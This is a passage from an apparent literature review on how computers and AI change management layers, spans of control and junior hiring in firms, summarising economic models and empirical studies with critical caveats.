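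The evidence was weaker for the model's more specific prediction that a tool that informs only managers leaves workers with fewer decisions. ERP was associated with slightly less autonomy for workers, but the difference was too uncertain to count as evidence. Plant managers with ERP also had slightly wider spans of control, while the model predicts narrower ones, but this difference was uncertain too.

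The effects are small. If autonomy scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations would move a typical plant manager from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile. Bloom and colleagues also calculated that a 60% increase in ERP use, roughly the gap in computer investment between Europe and the United States, would raise autonomy by 0.025 standard deviations. They call this substantial because raising the share of graduates in the workforce by about a quarter would have the same effect, but a more natural reading is that neither change would matter much.

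#### Cause and effect

Firms that already trust their plant managers may be more willing to buy ERP for them. If so, the software would not be the cause of the managers' autonomy. Bloom and colleagues tried to rule this out with instruments, which are factors that affect whether a firm has a technology but have no other connection with how the firm makes decisions.

For ERP, the study used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader, SAP, is based. Firms further away were less likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had less autonomy. Distance predicted the use of SAP's software but not of rival systems, which makes it less likely that distance reflected some general difference between regions.

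For networks, Bloom and colleagues used the price of leased telephone lines in each country, which varied partly because some governments had done more than others to open up telecommunications. High prices should matter most in industries that rely heavily on networks, so the researchers compared those industries with others in the same country. Where lines were expensive, the industries that relied on networks had fewer of them and gave plant managers more autonomy.

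Using both instruments together, Bloom and colleagues estimated that ERP raised autonomy by 1.6 standard deviations and that networks reduced it by 2.1. These estimates are about ten times as large as the ordinary ones for the same firms. The researchers suggest that errors in measuring technology had made the ordinary estimates too small, and that decentralised firms may find ERP harder to introduce. But this part of the study covered only 161 firms, all in continental Europe, and the instruments were fairly weak. A common rule of thumb requires a score of at least 10 on a standard test of instrument strength, and the published coefficients imply about 7 for each. Weak instruments can greatly exaggerate effects, so the study is much better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

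The evidence on CAD/CAM is thinner. Only 2.4% of the sample had it, or about 16 of 687 firms, and Bloom and colleagues had no instrumental variable for it. They also compared firms at a single point in time, so they could not observe whether a firm changed how it made decisions after installing a new system.

### Computers in trucks

On-board computers let trucking companies monitor and coordinate their drivers. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard studied how the computers spread in the United States between 1987 and 1997. Simpler devices recorded how a driver handled the truck. More advanced ones also showed dispatchers where the truck was and let them exchange messages with the driver.

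Drivers were less likely to own their trucks after on-board computers arrived, particularly on long hauls, according to a 2004 paper. A driver who owns her truck has reason to treat it carefully because she pays for the wear. Once a company could see how its employees drove, it no longer needed ownership to give drivers that incentive, so more drivers became employees.

Their 2003 paper separated the effects of the device's two uses. The monitoring features led companies with goods to ship to use their own fleets more. The features that helped dispatchers coordinate led these companies to hire outside carriers more, because a carrier with many customers could make better use of a truck once it knew where the truck was.

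Baker and Hubbard measured who owned the trucks and who employed the drivers, but did not count layers of management. A change of ownership is only an indirect sign of who decides, although an employed driver usually has less freedom to choose loads than one who owns the truck. Still, their work is some of the clearest evidence that a device's effects depend on which of its functions firms use, so the number of firms that own it is a poor guide to those effects.

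### Delegation when a technology is new

Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and co-authors (2007) offered a reason why firms might delegate more when a technology is new and take decisions back later. Head office learns about a new technology partly by watching other firms that have tried it. When few have, head office knows little and does better to leave the decision to a local manager who understands the technology, even though she may use that knowledge to pursue her own interests. As more firms try the technology, head office learns more from their results and has less reason to take that risk.

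The model predicts more delegation in firms close to the technological frontier, which have few others to copy. It predicts the same for young firms, which have little experience of their own, and for firms in varied industries, where one firm's results are a poor guide to another's. Acemoglu and co-authors found this among French and British firms in the 1990s. These patterns are correlations, and a young high-technology firm may delegate for many other reasons, such as having highly educated staff.

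This model is compatible with Bloom and colleagues' findings. Some information helps a plant manager solve her own problems, so she depends less on head office, while other information lets head office judge her choices and rely on her less.

### Reorganisation and delay

Firms often reorganised at the same time as they changed their computers. Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2002) found that computers contributed more to productivity in large American firms that had also reorganised work, for instance by letting teams make more decisions. Firms that combined the two also employed more skilled workers. Bresnahan and his colleagues argued that computers, reorganised work and skilled workers are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are in place.

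If they are right, a link between computers and autonomy is hard to interpret. Computers may have made it possible for some firms to delegate, but other firms may have bought computers because they had already delegated and so had more use for them.

Eve Caroli and John Van Reenen (2001) found that organisational change in British and French workplaces reduced the demand for unskilled workers and raised productivity more where the workforce was already skilled. Their concept of organisational change included both delayering and decentralisation, so their results cannot show whether removing a layer has the same effect when nobody below it gains any authority.

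Bloom and colleagues also found that firms with more graduates gave both plant managers and workers more autonomy, and that their plant managers had more direct reports. A company may therefore have less reason to let its workers make decisions than a competitor with the same software and more skilled staff.

Firms take time to reorganise around new technology. In one of the studies that Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed, Brynjolfsson, Thomas Malone and Vijay Gurbaxani found that American industries that invested more in information technology between 1975 and 1985 later employed fewer managers, but the full effect took up to five years to appear. Pinsonneault and Kraemer compare computers with the steam engine and the electric dynamo, which managers had to build into whole systems of production. Managers first made those systems highly centralised and only later allowed control to move down.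 A study that compares a firm just before and just after it buys new software could therefore miss most of the eventual change, or record only a temporary stage.

### Which findings apply to AI

The findings most likely to apply to AI are those that depend more on people's interests than on what a machine can do. Executives still want to save on salaries, and middle managers still want to protect their units. So a company that lets each department choose its own AI tools may end up with more managers than one where head office chooses for everybody. Competition can still lead a firm to cut layers while it is adopting new technology, so a cut that coincides with the arrival of AI may have another cause. Chief executives can still use a shorter hierarchy to get closer to the business.

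The trucking results also apply fairly directly to AI, because many AI tools record what people do while helping them do it. Software that drafts replies for a customer-service clerk can give her supervisor a record of every reply. As with the trucks, the effect depends on which of these functions the company uses.

Bloom and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and communication is still useful, but their estimates are not a good basis for predicting the effects of AI. Companies bought ERP and networks as separate products, so researchers could tell which firms had which. A single AI assistant can make it easier both to get knowledge and to communicate, and researchers can't tell from a list of firms that bought it which of these it helps more. With ERP, the plant manager also still had to work out what to do about the missing filters, whereas an AI system might propose a new production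 schedule or carry it out.

The failure of the 1958 forecast is also only limited reassurance for today's middle managers. Researchers who expected computers to increase the number of middle managers argued that someone had to filter, organise and interpret all the extra information. Generative AI can do some of that work. If middle managers kept their jobs because computers produced more reports than executives could read, software that reads and summarises those reports removes one reason to employ middle managers.

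It is harder to say whether AI will follow the pattern Acemoglu and co-authors described. Early adopters have few other firms to learn from, so they may leave decisions about AI to the staff who understand it best, then take back some of those decisions as lessons spread between firms. But if many firms buy the same few models, those lessons could spread quickly and the period of delegation might be short.

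## Economic models of AI inside a hierarchy

In Garicano's base model, technology only changes how easily people can learn or ask for help. AI can also solve problems itself, so economists have added it to the hierarchy as another problem solver, which firms can copy as many times as their computing power allows.

The models' predictions depend on where in the hierarchy a firm uses AI. A bank, for example, could have AI answer customers in place of its clerks, help the clerks answer customers, or answer the questions that clerks now take to an expert.

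*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) covers all three uses. In its model, people differ in the share of problems, z, that they can solve alone. As in Garicano's model, each question takes up a fraction h of a manager's time, so her span, the number of workers she can supervise, is 1/(h(1 − z)), where z is the share each worker can solve. Unlike in Garicano's model, she may not know the answer. Firms have at most two layers, workers and managers. If knowledge is spread evenly across the population and h is 0.5, the 76% of people who know least are workers and the other 24% are managers, with spans of between 2 and about 8.5.

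Every AI agent in the model can solve the same share of problems. Autonomous agents can both do a worker's job and give advice, while non-autonomous agents can only advise. Ide and Talamàs call an AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was a manager. In the example, the dividing line is the ability to solve 76% of problems. The line is higher where people know more or communicate more easily, so the same AI can be basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one.

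### AI as a worker

In a December 2024 draft, Ide and Talamàs consider an autonomous AI that can solve 42.5% of problems, which makes it basic. This AI gives firms a cheap supply of workers. Firms then want more managers to help those workers, so the most knowledgeable human workers become managers. Ide and Talamàs calculate that in a population of 100 million, the number of two-layer firms, each with one human manager, would rise from 23.6 million to 46.7 million, roughly doubling the share of people who are managers.

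Many of these managers have no human subordinates. Ide and Talamàs count AI agents in a manager's span, but a person who supervises only software has a span of zero under the usual definition. Even with AI agents included, the widest span falls from about 8.5 to 3.5, because the people who needed the least help are no longer workers.

Pay becomes more unequal. If a solved problem is worth 1, the most knowledgeable person's pay rises from 1.58 to 2 and the least knowledgeable person's falls from 0.36 to 0.27. The best managers now work with AI agents, so the remaining human workers get help from less knowledgeable managers and solve fewer problems. Ide and Talamàs cite research by Matt Beane and Callen Anthony, who found that junior analysts at investment banks grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over their tasks. This fits the prediction, but it is anecdotal evidence from one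 industry.

An AI agent in this model either solves a problem or passes it on, but real systems also give wrong answers that look right. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) assumes that a person has to check everything the AI produces. The firm in the paper has a layer of workers and a layer of experts, who represent middle managers and can solve any problem. AI can automate or assist the work of either layer, so there are four ways to deploy it.

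When AI automates workers' tasks, it takes the easiest share of them, r. Workers spend time v checking each result and time t redoing it if it is wrong, which happens with probability e. For each unit of work, the firm then needs this much of its workers' time:

1 − r + (v + e·t)·r

If checking a result takes 40% of the time needed to do the task by hand, redoing the task takes 80%, and one result in ten is wrong, each automated task takes an average of 48% of the original time. The firm needs fewer workers, but they have to know more because they must understand the automated tasks well enough to check them. The firm can afford to hire people who know more because it employs fewer of them.

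The span first narrows and then widens. With the values from one of Xu and colleagues' charts and an error rate of 10%, it starts at about 3.4 workers per expert. It falls to 3.25 when AI does 36% of the tasks, returns to its starting level at about 59% and reaches 5.8 at 80%. At first, the firm cuts workers slightly faster than experts. Later, the remaining workers know so much that they seldom ask for help. If the AI becomes capable and reliable enough, the firm employs only workers who can solve everything, and the expert layer disappears.

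Both models place all problems on one scale of difficulty, so any problem the AI can't solve is also hard for people. A manager who can solve 80% of all problems can solve only half of those that an AI with a 60% success rate can't. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. If the manager and the AI are good at different things, she may do better on the problems it passes to her than on a random selection. A hierarchy can then be worthwhile because it gives her problems that suit her better, even if each takes her as long as one of her own and she handles no more of them. Firms might therefore put people above AI because they know different things, without widening each manager's span of control.

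### AI as an assistant to workers

In Ide and Talamàs's model, a non-autonomous AI does not compete with workers because it cannot do their jobs, and it is cheap to use because the computing power it needs would otherwise sit idle. The least knowledgeable people gain most from it. In their example, an AI that can solve 42.5% of problems raises the lowest pay from 0.36 to 0.43 if it is non-autonomous, but reduces it to 0.27 if it is autonomous.

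People who know almost as much as the AI still ask a human manager, because the AI could rarely help them and in this model they can ask only once. Total output is lower when AI can only give advice than when it is autonomous and can also do workers' jobs, so a government that imposed that limit would trade some output for more equal pay.

Xu and colleagues model AI assistance as closing part of the gap between what a worker and an expert can do. If the AI closes half of the gap, a worker who can solve 40% of problems alone can handle 70%. However, she cannot tell whether the AI is right about the extra 30%, so an expert has to check that work. Assistance is worthwhile only if checking and correcting the work take less of the expert's time than answering the question directly.

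The firm responds by hiring people who know less. This saves on wages but gives the experts more to do, so the span may narrow before the AI is good enough to widen it. Suppose an expert takes 0.8 units of time to answer a question and 0.3 to check a result, and one result in ten is wrong. Before AI, the firm hires workers who can solve 65% of problems alone, and the span is about 3.6. As the AI improves, the span falls to 3.25 and then rises towards 3.8, by which point the workers can solve only 31% of problems without the AI.

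### AI as the expert above the workers

An advanced autonomous AI answers workers' questions more cheaply than many managers can. In Ide and Talamàs's example, an AI that can solve 85% of problems advises the least knowledgeable workers, and the least knowledgeable managers go back to doing workers' jobs. The remaining managers have wider spans of control. The widest span rises from about 8.5 to 13, and the managers with that span supervise AI agents. A firm with a single human employee can then produce more than any firm did before AI.

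Everyone who can solve less than 63% or more than 95% of problems earns more than before. Those who earn less are in between, and they include the managers who lost their positions.

Ide and Talamàs treat a wider span of control as a sign of decentralisation, because a manager can supervise more workers only if those workers solve more problems themselves. This is reasonable when the workers are people, but when they are AI agents, a wide span shows that software solves most of the problems, which gives no employee any new decisions to make.

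The gains at the top also depend on the AI knowing less than the best people. If it could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people would lose too. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more work than people and AI together can do. If there were enough computing power to do all of it, everybody who knew less than the AI would be unemployed.

In Xu and colleagues' model, a worker who gets stuck asks the AI first, and a human expert reviews whatever she produces with its guidance. The firm again hires workers who know less. Once the firm has adopted the AI, making it more reliable further reduces how much workers need to know. Making it more capable leaves that amount unchanged and only lets the AI answer some questions that workers used to take to a human expert.

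With the same costs as in the assistant example, the firm adopts the AI as an expert once it can handle about 48% of problems. The span then drops immediately from 3.6 to about 2.1. Workers can now solve only 31% of problems alone, and the experts have to check everything the AI helped with. The span returns to 3.6 only once the AI can handle about 96% of problems.

AI can also help the experts themselves by finding information or drafting replies. This shortens each consultation, but an expert who receives a faulty draft has to start again. The firm gains only if the AI's error rate is lower than the share of time it saves. Here too, the firm hires workers who know less, so the span may narrow at first.

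### Whether it is a mistake to flatten early

Xu and colleagues conclude that firms should not flatten their hierarchies in anticipation of better AI, because they would run short of people to check its work and handle difficult cases. They call such flattening "counterproductive". The warning needs several assumptions:

- **A person checks everything.** If experts could check a sample, or if software tests caught most errors, they would have time to supervise more workers.
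- **Errors remain common as AI improves.** Xu and colleagues treat the error rate as independent of capability, because some more advanced models have made as many errors as their predecessors or more. They report that their main results also hold if the rate falls with capability.
- **The firm changes whom it hires.** When AI assists workers or answers their questions, the span narrows only because the firm switches to less knowledgeable workers. If it keeps its present staff, the same formulas give a wider span straight away.
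- **Workers start at the right level.** When AI automates workers' tasks, the formulas give an early narrowing only if workers could previously solve less than half of all problems alone. When AI assists workers or speeds up experts, they give one only if workers could solve more than half. So the span cannot narrow at first under all four deployments in the same firm.
- **Managers are experts.** The model has no managers who mainly pass on information, and with only two layers it has no middle layer to remove.
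- **The early stage lasts.** The model finds the best structure for each level of AI capability but includes no time or rehiring costs. If AI improves quickly, a shortage of experts might be brief.

A firm can also need fewer managers even as the span narrows. When AI automates workers' tasks, the number of experts needed for a given output falls from the beginning. In the numerical example, when the span is narrowest, the number of experts has fallen by 16% and the number of workers by 19%. The firm could safely cut managers at that stage, as long as it cut workers slightly more.

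The warning against flattening early is most convincing for a firm that lets AI answer its workers' questions, requires an expert to review the results, and hires less knowledgeable workers as a result. A bank that did all this and cut its experts would probably run into trouble. The model does not support applying the warning as a general rule to other firms.

### A limit on how many people one manager can supervise

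Alex Farach, an economist at Microsoft, starts from the manager's time. In the September 2026 version of Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, each direct report takes up a fraction c of it:

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the value of c before AI, K is the amount of AI the firm has, and γ measures how effectively AI reduces routine coordination. The remaining part, f, is time spent on important decisions that nobody can easily test first. In a newsroom, for example, AI can draft routine items, but an editor must still decide whether to run a contested story. A manager can supervise at most 1/c people, so her span can never exceed 1/f.

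Suppose that each report takes up a tenth of a manager's time before AI (c₀ = 0.1) and that f is 0.04. The span starts at 10, reaches 20 when γK is 5, and stays below 25 however much AI the firm adds. With a span of 10, a firm with 10,000 workers needs four layers of managers. It still needs four at a span of 20, and needs only three once the span passes about 21.5. The number of managers falls from 1,111 towards about 417, so the firm can cut more than half of its managers but only one layer.

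If f is zero, the span has no limit. It is 60 when γK is 5, and at 100 the firm needs only two layers of managers. Whether AI can keep flattening firms therefore depends on f, which Farach assumes rather than measures.

The limit also exists only if these decisions increase with the number of people a manager supervises. If they take up a fixed half of her week regardless of her team's size, they halve her span, but it can keep growing. Farach suggests measuring whether managers still spend as much time per subordinate reviewing important decisions after AI takes over the routine work.

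The available evidence is indirect. Farach cites a benchmark of decisions in software and research projects. AI models chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21% of the time when it would have emerged only after much more work. Some decisions are evidently harder for AI, but the benchmark did not measure managers' time. Extra training raised one model's accuracy on engineering decisions by nearly 18 percentage points, so f may fall as AI improves.

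### Which ranks AI replaces first

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models which jobs in a hierarchy a firm would hand to AI. The firm gives each task to a person or an AI, whichever costs less once risk is included. A person's cost includes pay, errors, absence and turnover. An AI's cost includes development, operation, unreliability, breaches of regulations and damage to the firm's reputation. The development cost per use falls as the firm uses the system more. For example, $1 million adds $1,000 to the cost of each use over 1,000 uses, but only $10 over 100,000.

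The principle that a firm saves money by replacing a person with cheaper AI is close to a truism. The more interesting result is that the pressure to replace people can be highest in the middle ranks. This might happen if replacing more senior people saves more but their work is harder to hand over to AI. Suppose that replacing somebody in each of five ranks, from lowest to highest, would save 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, and that AI could take over 90%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10% of their work. Multiplying the two gives expected savings of 0.9, 1.6, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.5, which peak in the middle rank. If AI could instead take over 90%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the lowest rank would be the most exposed.

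Banerjee and colleagues find a peak in the middle of the hierarchy only if savings and feasibility vary with rank in a particular way, and they do not show that this happens in real firms. Their result on flattening is weaker still, because they come close to assuming the conclusion. They find that AI reduces the number of layers if, in any firm with more layers than would be best without AI, removing one would not raise costs once AI is available. They also leave out who has the right to decide, so a firm in their model could lose its middle managers without becoming more or less centralised.

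### How the predictions compare

In the table, "decisions" means who settles problems in practice. None of the models describes how formal decision rights would change.

| Model and position of AI | Layers | Span | Decisions | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ide and Talamàs: basic AI as a worker | At most two, by assumption | Widest spans shrink | AI settles routine cases and more people handle exceptions | A smaller share of people handles exceptions after AI takes over routine work |
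| Ide and Talamàs: AI that only advises workers | At most two, by assumption | Human managers keep only the more knowledgeable workers | The least knowledgeable workers settle more cases with AI's help | The most knowledgeable people gain most from advice-only AI |
| Ide and Talamàs: advanced AI as an expert and worker | At most two, by assumption | Remaining managers' spans widen, partly with AI agents | AI takes over from the least knowledgeable managers | More people become managers although AI can answer most questions |
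| Xu and colleagues: AI as a worker | Two, possibly falling to one | May narrow, then widens | Workers check AI and settle more cases themselves | Firms lower their entry requirements after automating workers' tasks |
| Xu and colleagues: AI as an assistant to workers or experts | Two | May narrow, then widens | Workers settle fewer cases without AI or an expert | Firms raise their entry requirements |
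| Xu and colleagues: AI as an expert | Two | Drops on adoption, then widens | AI guides workers and experts review the results | Spans widen when barely capable AI arrives, despite full checking and less knowledgeable recruits |
| Farach: AI as an aid to managers | Fall, but not below a minimum if f is above zero | Widens towards 1/f | Fewer managers make the important decisions | Time spent on important decisions per subordinate falls towards zero |
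| Banerjee and colleagues: AI at any rank | Fall only if a layer is already redundant | Widens if layers fall and capacity stays the same | Not modelled | Firms keep people in jobs that AI could do at lower cost, risk included, with no rule requiring it |

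## Layers and manager numbers in firms that adopted AI

The economic models' predictions differ mostly because the models put AI in different positions, and studies of real firms seldom record which position a firm chose. These studies can still show whether firms that adopted AI ended up with fewer layers, or a smaller share of managers, than similar firms that did not. The main studies all use American data, and none measured decision rights, so their results describe the shape of hierarchies but not who makes the decisions.

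### Firms that hired AI specialists

Babina and colleagues followed 1,218 US public companies from 2010 to 2018, before generative AI. They left out the technology sector to study firms that use AI rather than make it. They measured AI investment by the share of employees with AI skills, because firms relied heavily on such people to put AI to use.

To find these employees, they first calculated how often each skill in job advertisements appeared alongside a core AI skill such as machine learning. The figure was 96.5% for recurrent neural networks and 0.3% for Microsoft Office. They then searched résumés for the 67 terms most closely tied to AI, looking in job titles, job descriptions, patents, publications and awards.

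The junior band covers everyone who doesn't manage anyone, including experienced specialists, and makes up nearly 70% of employees. Team leaders and middle managers make up 20%, and department heads and executives make up 11%.

Babina and colleagues found that when a firm's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its share of junior employees rose by 1.6 percentage points more, and its middle and senior shares each fell by about 0.8 points. They report these changes as percentages, but the figures are percentage points. In a firm with 10,000 employees, that difference would mean about 2,940 managers instead of 3,100, and 2.4 other employees per manager instead of 2.2.

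That is a modest change, although the junior share of the average firm rose by only 0.18 points over the same eight years. Ordinary software may have an effect of about the same size. Gulati and colleagues found that managerial intensity, the number of managers relative to firm size, fell by 3% in public companies that adopted collaboration software between 2010 and 2019. The two figures are only roughly comparable because their measure excludes first-line supervisors.

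"Junior" in these results means low in rank, not young or unskilled. The same increase in AI workers was associated with a fall of 7.3 percentage points in the share of employees without a degree. Firms also asked for about half a year more education in their job advertisements, with no clear increase in the experience they required. So they seem to have become flatter partly by employing more graduates who manage nobody. Babina and colleagues got similar results when they left out the AI specialists, so these graduates were not just the specialists.

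The main doubt about this study's result is that firms hiring AI specialists may have been changing their workforces for other reasons. Fast-growing firms, for instance, may find it easier to add junior staff than managers. Babina and colleagues found that growing firms did shift towards junior staff, but controlling for sales growth did not change the link between AI and that shift.

### Layers in public companies

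Of these researchers, only Ewens and Giroud counted layers, which they inferred from people's moves between jobs. In the October 2025 version of their study, they tested whether a company had fewer layers in years when more of its job advertisements mentioned AI skills. This part of the study covered 1,491 companies.

An increase of one percentage point in the AI share of advertisements was associated with about 0.6% fewer layers. At that rate, a company with ten layers would have to raise the share by about 17 points to lose one layer, which is probably far more than most companies outside the technology sector have done.

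The estimate is also uncertain. If AI had no effect on layers, chance would produce a result this far from zero about 7% of the time, and the usual margin of error runs from 1.3% fewer layers to very slightly more. Ewens and Giroud tried three other measures of AI and found fewer layers each time, again with borderline significance. But all four measures come from the same job advertisements, so the three extra results add little independent evidence.

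Ewens and Giroud again report flatter hierarchies after AI adoption in the revised version of their paper, but the average company there has six layers, down from ten in the earlier version. If the percentage effect were the same as before, a one-point increase in AI advertisements would remove about 0.04 of a layer.

Other events seem to affect the number of layers more than AI adoption does. In the paper's October 2025 version, layers at pharmaceutical companies rose by roughly 3% to 4% after the Covid-19 pandemic increased demand for their products. To offset that, a company would need to raise the AI share of its job advertisements by some five or six percentage points.

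Two features of the data limit what the result can show about present-day AI. The AI comparison covers fewer than four years per company, against about seven in the full sample, so it probably includes little of the period since generative AI arrived. Ewens and Giroud also ranked each company's jobs using all years of résumés together, so the yearly count of layers could presumably fall either because a company removed managers, which is delayering in the usual sense, or because it stopped filling its lowest-ranked jobs, which is not.

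This study is also not fully independent of the previous one. Ewens and Giroud took their AI measures from Babina's team, and both groups inferred hierarchies from online résumés of people at US public companies. Agreement between the two studies is some evidence, but an error in the AI data or a bias in who posts a résumé could affect both.

### Firms that pay for generative AI

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) measured adoption by what firms paid for AI. They combined payment records from Ramp, which processes companies' card spending and bills, with staff data that Revelio Labs compiled from online profiles. The records cover 21,559 US firms between January 2021 and February 2026. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, to exclude one-off experiments by employees.

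Heavy adopters are the third of adopters that spent the most per employee in those three months. They spent an average of about $34 per employee per month, often on coding agents or direct access to models as well as chat subscriptions. The other two-thirds, the light adopters, spent about $3.

Kharazian and colleagues compared each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did so with similar intensity. This is better than comparing adopters with firms that never adopted AI, because adopters were already growing faster before they bought any.

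| Change over the two years after adoption | Heavy adopters | Light adopters |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 10.2% more | No clear change |
| Entry-level employees | 12.0% more | No clear change |
| Managers | 6.7% more | No clear change |
| Entry-level share | 1.1 points higher | 0.5 points lower |
| Manager share | 1.5 points lower | 0.7 points higher |

Firms that adopted AI heavily employed more managers, but managers became a smaller share of their workforce. For example, a firm with 1,000 employees, including 400 managers, would end up with 1,102 employees and 427 managers if it grew at the rates in the table. Its manager share would fall from 40% to 38.7%, making it flatter without dismissing any managers or removing a layer.

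If a company cut 50 of its 400 managers and nobody else, its manager share would fall further, to 36.8%. The first firm has more managers than before and the second has fewer, but someone who looked only at the manager share would see the same change in both, just larger in the second.

The average heavy adopter has only 27 employees, so growth of 10% adds fewer than three people, and a firm of that size has few layers to remove. Light adopters are much larger, averaging 193 employees, and more numerous, so they employ about 95% of the people at adopting firms in the sample. The slight rise in the manager share at light adopters therefore applies to most of these workers.

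#### Growth that AI may not have caused

Two years after adoption, heavy adopters had an estimated 57% more employees than the comparison firms, although few firms had used AI for that long and the figure is very uncertain. This growth seems too large for the software alone to explain, given that a firm of 27 people spends about $900 a month on AI, or $34 per person.

New funding is a plausible alternative explanation. About 34% of adopters had venture capital, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may hire junior staff and buy AI tools in the same few months. Comparing it with later adopters removes lasting differences between the firms, but not the effect of the new funding on both decisions.

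Heavy adopters' total headcount already differed from the comparison firms' in three of the eleven months tested before adoption. Their manager share did not differ in any of those months, so the result on manager share is somewhat more credible than the result on growth. The employment gains were statistically clear only in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies.

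Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio Labs. Both companies benefit when people find their data useful, and outsiders cannot easily check private payment records. These concerns don't justify dismissing the study, which openly reports its unfavourable test results. But it ends by advising young people to choose an employer that uses AI over an otherwise similar one that does not, which goes well beyond what its results support.

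### Fewer young workers

Two other research teams found that generative AI is associated with fewer jobs for junior workers, while senior workers have kept theirs. A firm becomes more top-heavy if it keeps the same number of managers but has fewer people below them.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés to track employment by seniority at 285,000 US firms between 2015 and 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply compared with firms that did not adopt, while senior employment stayed about the same.

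In the May 2026 version, Hosseini and Lichtinger describe two ways this could happen. AI can take over tasks that junior workers used to do, and it can make the remaining workers productive enough that the firm needs fewer of them.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares occupations rather than firms, using payroll records from ADP for millions of US workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025, but there is still no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

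Such a gap could raise a firm's share of managers without changing its number of layers. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, made up of 20 managers, 50 experienced staff and 30 young recruits. If it employed 19% fewer young recruits and changed nothing else, it would have about 94 employees, and its manager share would rise from 20% to 21.2%. Each manager would have slightly fewer people to manage.

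This example assumes that the young workers all did exposed jobs and that the firm did not respond by cutting supervisors. It might well cut them over time, because supervisors with fewer people below them have less to do. A fall in junior hiring could therefore make a firm more top-heavy at first and lead it to remove managers later. Neither team's data on juniors can show how often that happens.

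#### Interest rates as an alternative explanation

Firms may have stopped hiring young people for reasons unrelated to AI. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely circulated chart in which US share prices rise by more than 70% from November 2022 while job openings fall by more than 30%. Many people suspected AI was the cause, but interest rates also rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and companies often cut recruitment first when borrowing costs rise.

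Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered this objection in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They accept that interest rates affect overall employment, but argue that rates do not explain well a decline that falls mainly on entry-level workers in exposed jobs. In the November 2025 version of the main study, they had also allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, and still found a relative decline of 16%. The decline persisted when they excluded technology firms, which had hired heavily during the pandemic and might have been correcting for that.

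These checks make a general downturn an unlikely explanation. They do less to rule out causes that specifically affected exposed occupations, such as companies moving programming or customer service to other countries.

### Why the results on junior workers differ

Kharazian and colleagues found more entry-level workers at heavy adopters, and Babina and colleagues found a larger share of junior workers at firms that invested in AI. Differences in whom each team counted and where explain much of the apparent conflict with studies that found fewer junior workers.

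The older result is a poor guide to what firms do today because the technology has changed. Firms that wanted predictive AI before 2019 often had to hire people to build it, many of whom managed nobody. A firm can now buy generative AI by subscription and use it for writing, coding and analysis that it used to give to new hires. This objection does not apply to the study by Kharazian and colleagues, whose adopters were paying for generative AI.

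If a company replaces five 23-year-old programmers with five 35-year-old programmers who also manage nobody, it employs fewer young people but its manager share stays the same. Babina and colleagues would put both groups in the junior band. In the payroll study, only the younger group would count as young workers. The 19% gap therefore does not necessarily mean that hierarchies have become more top-heavy, because experienced specialists may have taken some of the jobs.

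Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed jobs with less exposed ones. A growing firm can hire more young people in total and still widen the gap between the two if it hires most of them for less exposed work. There is weak evidence of this among heavy adopters, where the number of entry-level staff grew by 12.0% but the number of entry-level engineers grew by only 6.3%. The evidence is weak because Kharazian and colleagues added one to each headcount before calculating growth, to avoid problems with zeros, and this understates growth in small groups such as the junior engineers of a 27-person firm.

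The rise in entry-level hiring comes entirely from heavy adopters, which are mostly small. Among light adopters, the entry-level share fell and the manager share rose, the same direction as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's results. Most employees of adopting firms work for light adopters, so junior jobs can decline across the workforce even while a group of start-ups hires rapidly.

In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it. A firm that advertises for an integrator may intend to automate existing processes, while a software start-up with a large AI bill may be using it to develop products faster and hiring people to sell and support them. Both count as adopters of generative AI, but the first may have reason to hire fewer junior workers and the second to hire more.

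The choice of comparison firms, by contrast, does not explain the disagreement. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared adopters with firms that had not adopted. When Kharazian and colleagues compared their adopters with firms that never adopted, entry-level employment was about 4% higher at light adopters and 12% higher at heavy ones, which widens the disagreement. They put little weight on those figures because light adopters in particular had been growing faster all along.

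The remaining disagreement is about junior employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger report a sharp fall at adopting firms, while Kharazian and colleagues found no clear change among light adopters, with a margin of error from about a 5% fall to a 2% rise. Applying both definitions of adoption to the same firms would show whether the difference comes from the type of firm or from how firms use AI.

The findings on young workers fit two cases that economists have modelled. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a basic AI that does workers' jobs raises the share of people who are managers. In Xu and colleagues' model, a firm that automates workers' tasks hires more knowledgeable people, and new graduates generally know less about the job. Heavy adopters fit neither pattern, but both models describe how a firm would organise a given kind of work, and a start-up that is adding products and customers is also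 changing the work.

The findings of fewer layers and fewer juniors may also conflict less than they seem to. If a company can lose a layer by no longer filling its lowest-ranked jobs, Ewens and Giroud could record it as flatter even as its share of managers rises. Researchers could check this by reporting whether the missing layers were at the bottom, in the middle or near the top.

### Whether flat firms adopt AI

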